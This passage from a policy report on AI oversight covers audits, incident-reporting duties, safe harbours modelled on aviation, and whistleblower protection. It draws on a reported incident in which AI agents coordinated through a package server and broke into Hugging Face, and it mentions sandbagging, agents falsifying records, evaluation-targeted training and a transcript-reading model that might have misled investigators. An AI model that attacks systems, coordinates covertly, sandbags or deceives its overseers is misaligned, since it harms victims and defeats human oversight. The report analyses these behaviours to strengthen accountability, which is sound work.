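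The investigation was fairly rigorous within its scope. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion, which could have skewed the sample. The investigators later received 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the message board. By tracing random messages, they concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI redacted some details of how the main model was trained, and the investigators say they noted any other redactions that were important to their conclusions.

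Two limits on the evidence are more troubling. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, so they could not test how it would behave in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens, even though Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Another company's model would have been a more independent reader, but OpenAI would have had to let it process confidential transcripts.

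OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* accurately describes the work as an assessment of the models' behaviour. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate key findings. The investigators thought the exercise set an excellent precedent, and OpenAI invited them back twice when they needed more data. But an evaluator who relies on the developer's invitation can't insist on examining questions the developer would rather leave out.

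METR has since asked for more access in future investigations, including the ability to search training data for similar earlier incidents. For a deeper investigation, it suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### How much an auditor needs to see

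*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a model questions and read its answers. With access to the weights, an auditor can also examine the model's internal activity, try stronger attacks and retrain a copy to bring out hidden abilities. Documents, code and training data can help explain the results.

In the auditing game, retraining exposed a sandbagging model whose answers had looked innocent. But access to the model would not have been enough to answer the questions left out of the Hugging Face investigation, which require staff interviews, internal messages and records of who knew what.

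#### Auditors inside the company

One way to get that access is to employ the auditors. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose a team that reports to the company's board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. The team could audit three things:

| What the team checks | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
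|---|---|---|
| The model, including its dangerous abilities and refusals | Quickly, as people find new ways round safeguards | High; needs scarce specialists and can delay a release |
| The systems around it, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Medium; ordinary security auditors have many of the skills |
| Governance, such as who can stop a release and how warnings reach them | Slowest | Low |

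System and governance audits would cover much of what METR and Redwood had to leave out. For example, auditors might have asked why the people repairing the package server in July didn't know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May.

Internal auditors lack independence because they work for the company, and the Gujarat trial found widespread false reporting when the assessed party paid the auditor. Reporting to the board helps if directors want to hear bad news, but they may also want the next model to go on sale. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal head of audit bring in outside specialists. A regulator could strengthen this arrangement by having a separate evaluator repeat a random share of the internal team's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

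Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to making someone responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate, and to reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code lets them choose who does the checking.

#### The power to demand access

Governments can also compel access. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can demand access to the model through a technical interface or the source code, and it can fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect in August 2026. But the Commission must give its reasons and set a deadline for access, so the developer knows that a test is coming and roughly what it is for.

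California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required yearly third-party audits, but SB 53 does not. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as an approach that trusts companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies verify their claims. It also says that California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach, which is different from having a right to inspect before an incident occurs.

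### Security, cost and disruption

Developers have a serious security objection to deeper audits. Anyone who can copy a model's weights could leak or sell them, and a full description of a model's dangerous abilities might help an attacker. Gomez and colleagues suggest giving auditors different levels of access for a limited time, in a closed environment from which they can't take data. METR and Redwood's work on OpenAI's premises shows that outsiders can examine sensitive transcripts in this way, though six days was a short time to investigate an incident involving more than a thousand agents.

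Good audits are also expensive. The flat fee in Gujarat was nearly twice what plants had been paying, but the cheaper audits had given the regulator little reliable information. Scientific American's *Job Killer?* reports that Levine and colleagues estimated that extending random safety inspections across the United States would save about $6 billion. They extrapolated that figure from one state, and no comparable estimate exists for AI, where the main benefit would be a lower chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure.

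A shortage of qualified people may be harder to overcome than a shortage of money. Gujarat had more than thirty audit firms to assign at random. If only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model, a developer will deal with the same ones repeatedly, and random assignment will do less to keep the testers independent. Regulators could start with system and governance audits, which need fewer AI specialists, and use the specialists they have for random rechecks of model tests.

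Inspections can also slow a company down. Anupam Jena, who co-wrote the hospital study, called an inspection "an enormous fire drill", yet fewer patients died. Levine and colleagues found no detectable loss of jobs or sales at the inspected workplaces. Neither result is strong evidence about an AI developer whose next release has to wait for an auditor. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of one model would miss roughly two releases in three, while an audit of every release could delay each one. Random checks after release would avoid most of the delay, but they would come too late to prevent harm that a model caused while only its developer was using it.

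## Reporting duties, protection from penalty and whistleblower channels

Auditors usually spend only a few days at a developer, while its employees work there all year. In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents using a package server as a message board, about six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator learns what employees know only if someone reports it, and that person may suffer for doing so. In Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting, a regulator gets more reports by increasing the risk of staying silent or reducing the penalty for those who report. Aviation authorities have tried both approaches for decades.

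### How American pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain that October. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts that United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the space agency NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that such warnings would reach everyone. The FAA pays for much of it, but NASA, which can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, receives the reports.

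NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to each one:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends in a report online or by post. Its top part, the identification strip, gives the sender's name and address.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, NASA can send a warning, without names, to whoever is able to fix it.
3. An analyst may phone the sender to clarify details.
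4. NASA removes everything that could identify the sender and returns the date-stamped strip as proof of filing.
5. NASA destroys the original. If the report merited full analysis, an anonymous version goes into a public database.

The strip matters if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way. It can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

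- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

Confidentiality also has limits. Under the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, an older version of the rules, NASA passed on reports of accidents and crimes with the names attached.

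This protection works like insurance. If a controller notices that a pilot flew at the wrong altitude, the pilot might hear from the FAA weeks later and could then produce the strip. The strip would be of little use if nobody else could have found out, so the value of promised leniency depends partly on a real chance of detection.

### Denmark's duty to report

Reporting to Denmark's aviation authority was once voluntary, and people who reported had no protection from prosecution or publicity. In 1997 a freedom of information law forced the authority to disclose the reports' contents. In 1998 it received half as many reports as in 1996, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors.

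Denmark's parliament unanimously changed the law in 2001. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) explains that pilots, air traffic controllers and others must now report incidents or face a fine. Those who report within 72 hours are protected from prosecution and discipline, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. The reports are exempt from freedom of information requests, and revealing a reporter's identity is an offence. Employers can still retrain a controller or withdraw a certificate for safety reasons, but not as a punishment.

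Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year under the new system, compared with 15 the year before. Much of the increase came from a wider definition of what had to be reported, so it was not the 65-fold rise in honesty that people often cite. Only 40 to 50 of the new reports concerned aircraft that had come too close together, roughly triple the previous year's number, since all 15 earlier reports seem to have been of that kind. Most of the others described less serious problems, such as small deviations from procedure. Pilots' reports of operational incidents rose by more than 75%, according to *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), which Denmark presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

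The duty, the immunity and the secrecy were introduced together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The collapse in the late 1990s followed disclosure and not a new penalty, which suggests that secrecy mattered a lot. The duty also makes silence riskier for both pilots and controllers, because each knows that the other has to report. When a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is safe only if he or she reports it too.

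In the Netherlands, by contrast, police prosecuted three air traffic controllers in 2000 over an aircraft that had strayed onto a runway at Amsterdam's airport. FlightGlobal cited what happened to incident reporting afterwards as evidence that such prosecutions discourage people from reporting.

### Why the reports can't measure danger

NASA's aviation reporting system received about 400 reports a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. The number grew because more people knew about the system, they could report online, and airlines' own reporting schemes now forward reports electronically, so the increase does not mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. The yearly total fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. Dividing by the number of flights would correct for the drop in flights but not for changes in people's willingness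 to report.

SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* advises caution about any statistical claim based only on how often events are reported. Mandatory systems also miss events. A Eurocontrol official told FlightGlobal that for every incident a controller reports, probably more than ten go unreported.

Severity can help show whether a rise in reports comes from more reporting or more incidents. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation found that reports of aircraft flying too close together, measured per 10,000 flights, rose by 25% in 2024, even excluding a newly added category. Their average severity fell. This would happen if staff had begun to report minor cases they used to let pass, but a real increase in minor cases could produce the same pattern.

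Protected reports are valuable mainly for their content, and one clear report can be enough to get a hazard fixed. After NASA passed on a warning in 2023 about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for an active one.

A regulator that scores firms on their incident reports may discourage them from reporting. Danish airlines reported half as many incidents in 1998 as in 1996, probably because more incidents went unreported. If the airlines had been competing for contracts on those counts, the drop would have looked like an improvement in safety. A promise not to fine a firm does little to encourage reporting if a high count will lose it customers. NASA largely avoids the problem by removing identifying details from reports, so a regulator can't use them to rank firms.

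A validator who needs to know how often a problem occurs should use records that the reporters don't write. According to SKYbrary, many American airlines automatically monitor flight data and encourage crews to send in an explanation when the data trigger an alert. The airline can then count events from the flight data and use the crews' reports to understand why they happened. AI validators could similarly estimate how often a problem occurs from random samples of transcripts, and use developers' protected reports to learn the causes.

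### Who exposes corporate misconduct

Whistleblowers often accuse an employer of deliberate wrongdoing, unlike pilots, who usually report their own momentary errors. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases that the companies' own management did not reveal, auditors exposed 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, exposed 7%.

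In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower alleged that they were fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. But health care differs in other ways, including how closely the government checks its bills. The study also covers only frauds that somebody exposed, so it doesn't show what share of all fraud employees reveal.

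Most complaints are made only within the company. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American listed companies. Companies with more reports went on to have fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over three years.

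This result is also a correlation. Managers who listen may both receive more complaints and break fewer rules, in which case a hotline at a badly run company would achieve much less than the correlation suggests. The result is still evidence against treating many internal reports as a sign of a bad company, an error closely related to surveillance bias.

### Legal protection for AI employees

Employees of AI companies also get little help from ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report violations of the law, because the danger they want to report may be legal. In 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements silenced them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly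 $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. An employee who sees even a 5% chance of losing that much by speaking up faces an expected loss of about $100,000, usually with no reward to offset it.

California and the EU have responded with different rules, and Congress has a bill of its own:

| | California's SB 53 | EU law | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
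|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors and others with a working connection to the company | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
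| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company | The AI Office, national authorities, or the company | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress, or the company |

SB 53 protects employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and it requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

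The main criticism is that too few people qualify for protection. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Earlier drafts had included contractors and unpaid advisers. An engineer who was repairing a server and happened to notice AI agents leaving each other messages would probably not qualify unless managing such risks was part of the job. Another California law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, so the gap matters most for dangers that break no law.

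The EU's AI Office opened an encrypted online channel in November 2025 for anonymous reports of suspected breaches of the AI Act. EU protection against retaliation for such reports began to apply in August 2026. This protection covers more people than California's law but fewer dangers. It depends on the national laws of EU countries, so it may be of little use to an employee in San Francisco.

The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in 2025, would fill many of these gaps. It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to strengthen it. Dozens of other AI bills were also before Congress (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026,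 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress overrode SB 53 without adding whistleblower protection, employees could have less protection than they do now.

People close to those talks said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motivation for them, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Resigning in public can evidently get attention, but the employee loses their job and their access to the information.

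### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the two sides disagree about the reason.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work requires a high degree of trust. It did not specify what they had done.

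The researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety inside the company.

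A letter that twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI on October 29 gave more details. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was one of the outside investigators of the breach. The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. The lawmakers asked what the three researchers had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

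The public evidence isn't enough to settle the dispute, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee trying to make a product safer can still break a genuine communications rule, and the company may enforce that rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. Disappearing messages may be a sensible precaution or a way to avoid scrutiny.

The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. If they can't tell which conversations with an outside evaluator are safe, some will talk to evaluators less. SB 53 would give them little reassurance, because METR and Redwood are not among the recipients it lists. Developers who invite outside investigators could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in writing, before the work begins, what staff may tell the investigators and how.

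### GovAI's seven proposals

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote in September 2026, makes seven proposals. Six of them would directly make some kind of gaming harder:

| Proposal | Route of gaming it restricts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | Narrow definition | Underreporting, since a near miss seldom has a victim to complain |
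| Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Narrow definition | Underreporting, since outsiders rarely see these systems |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | Underreporting of important facts | Incidents that nobody reports |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its source | Underreporting | Break-ins that the victim doesn't notice |
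| Specify which data developers must keep | Underreporting | Records that an agent has falsified |
| Pilot a safe harbour for early, candid reports | Underreporting | Incidents the developer hasn't noticed |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | None directly | Evaluation-targeted training presented as a fix |

The proposals' definitions are strong because they include near misses and internal systems, which would cover most of what California's rule left out in 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) likewise counts events that could have caused harm but didn't. But a wider rule gives developers more to leave out of their reports, and it needs the proposals on data and tracing to support it.

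Reliable agent tracing and rules on keeping data would both raise the chance of detection. Tracing could have shortened the five days between Hugging Face's announcement of the breach and OpenAI's, and made it riskier to stay silent. Rules on keeping data would stop a developer from lowering its incident count by deleting logs early.

None of the seven proposals does much about sandbagging or evaluation-targeted training. An investigator with access to preserved training data might discover either, but only after an incident. The last proposal could even encourage evaluation-targeted training. A developer that has to show it has fixed a failure might train its model on copies of the incident until the model passes, as Anthropic's early training against blackmail scenarios did, while similar behaviour persists in other situations. The follow-up should therefore use different scenarios from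 those used in the repair.

#### What a safe harbour could cover

Under a safe harbour, those who report promptly and honestly avoid some penalties. California already has two of the three elements of Denmark's system, a duty to report backed by fines and an exemption from public records requests, but it lacks the third, a promise of leniency. This matters because SB 53 also penalises a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, and an honest incident report may reveal that it did so.

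Copying the aviation rules exactly would not work. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If a report described a thousand agents attacking a company, readers could work out which developer was involved even with its name removed. A company can also deliberately run a test without monitoring, whereas a pilot who misreads an altimeter has made a mistake. A reasonable safe harbour would exclude deliberate violations, as the FAA's does, and would leave victims free to claim compensation. Individual employees are more like pilots, because there are far more of them than there are developers and they may fear punishment for their own mistakes.

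Leniency also weakens the incentive to prevent incidents, which is why Kaplow and Shavell would still make firms that report pay a penalty. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes legal safe harbours and also suggests a voluntary scheme in which developers would pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. The deposit would discourage hiding an incident only if there were some chance of discovery. If hiding one would forfeit $10 million and the chance of discovery were 10%, the deposit would add $1 million to the expected cost of hiding it.

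Making reporting easier may also help. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that New York's RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend infrastructure that reduces the work it takes. They also point out that a developer can't observe incidents involving models that others download and run themselves, so the companies that deploy those models should report too.

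### Duties that reward not looking

A reporting duty can discourage the work that would trigger it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, so a developer that does fewer assessments has less to report. Developers must report incidents within 15 days of discovering them, so one with weak monitoring may never have to report any. The whistleblower clause protects employees whose job is to deal with these risks, so a company that employs fewer people in those jobs has fewer protected employees.

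Developers' incentive to avoid looking for risks has limits. SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess the risks of internal use, so they cannot ignore the subject, and they need to understand their models for commercial reasons. But they still choose how thoroughly to investigate, and requiring a firm to report every result can lead it to produce fewer results, as in Leitner and Yilmaz's banking model.

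Regulators could reduce the problem by setting a minimum list of tests and searches in advance, on a schedule that doesn't depend on what the developer already suspects. They could then penalise a developer for not carrying them out, whatever the results would have been. They could also adopt the wording of the FAA's ten-day rule, which counts from when a pilot knew *or should have known* of a violation. This would stop a developer from gaining time through poor monitoring.

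Someone would have to decide what a developer should have known, and employees' warnings would be some of the best evidence. According to the House Democrats' letter, which cites The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, a rule whose reporting deadline runs from discovery would have neither rewarded OpenAI for acting on the warning nor penalized it for continuing the tests without proper monitoring.
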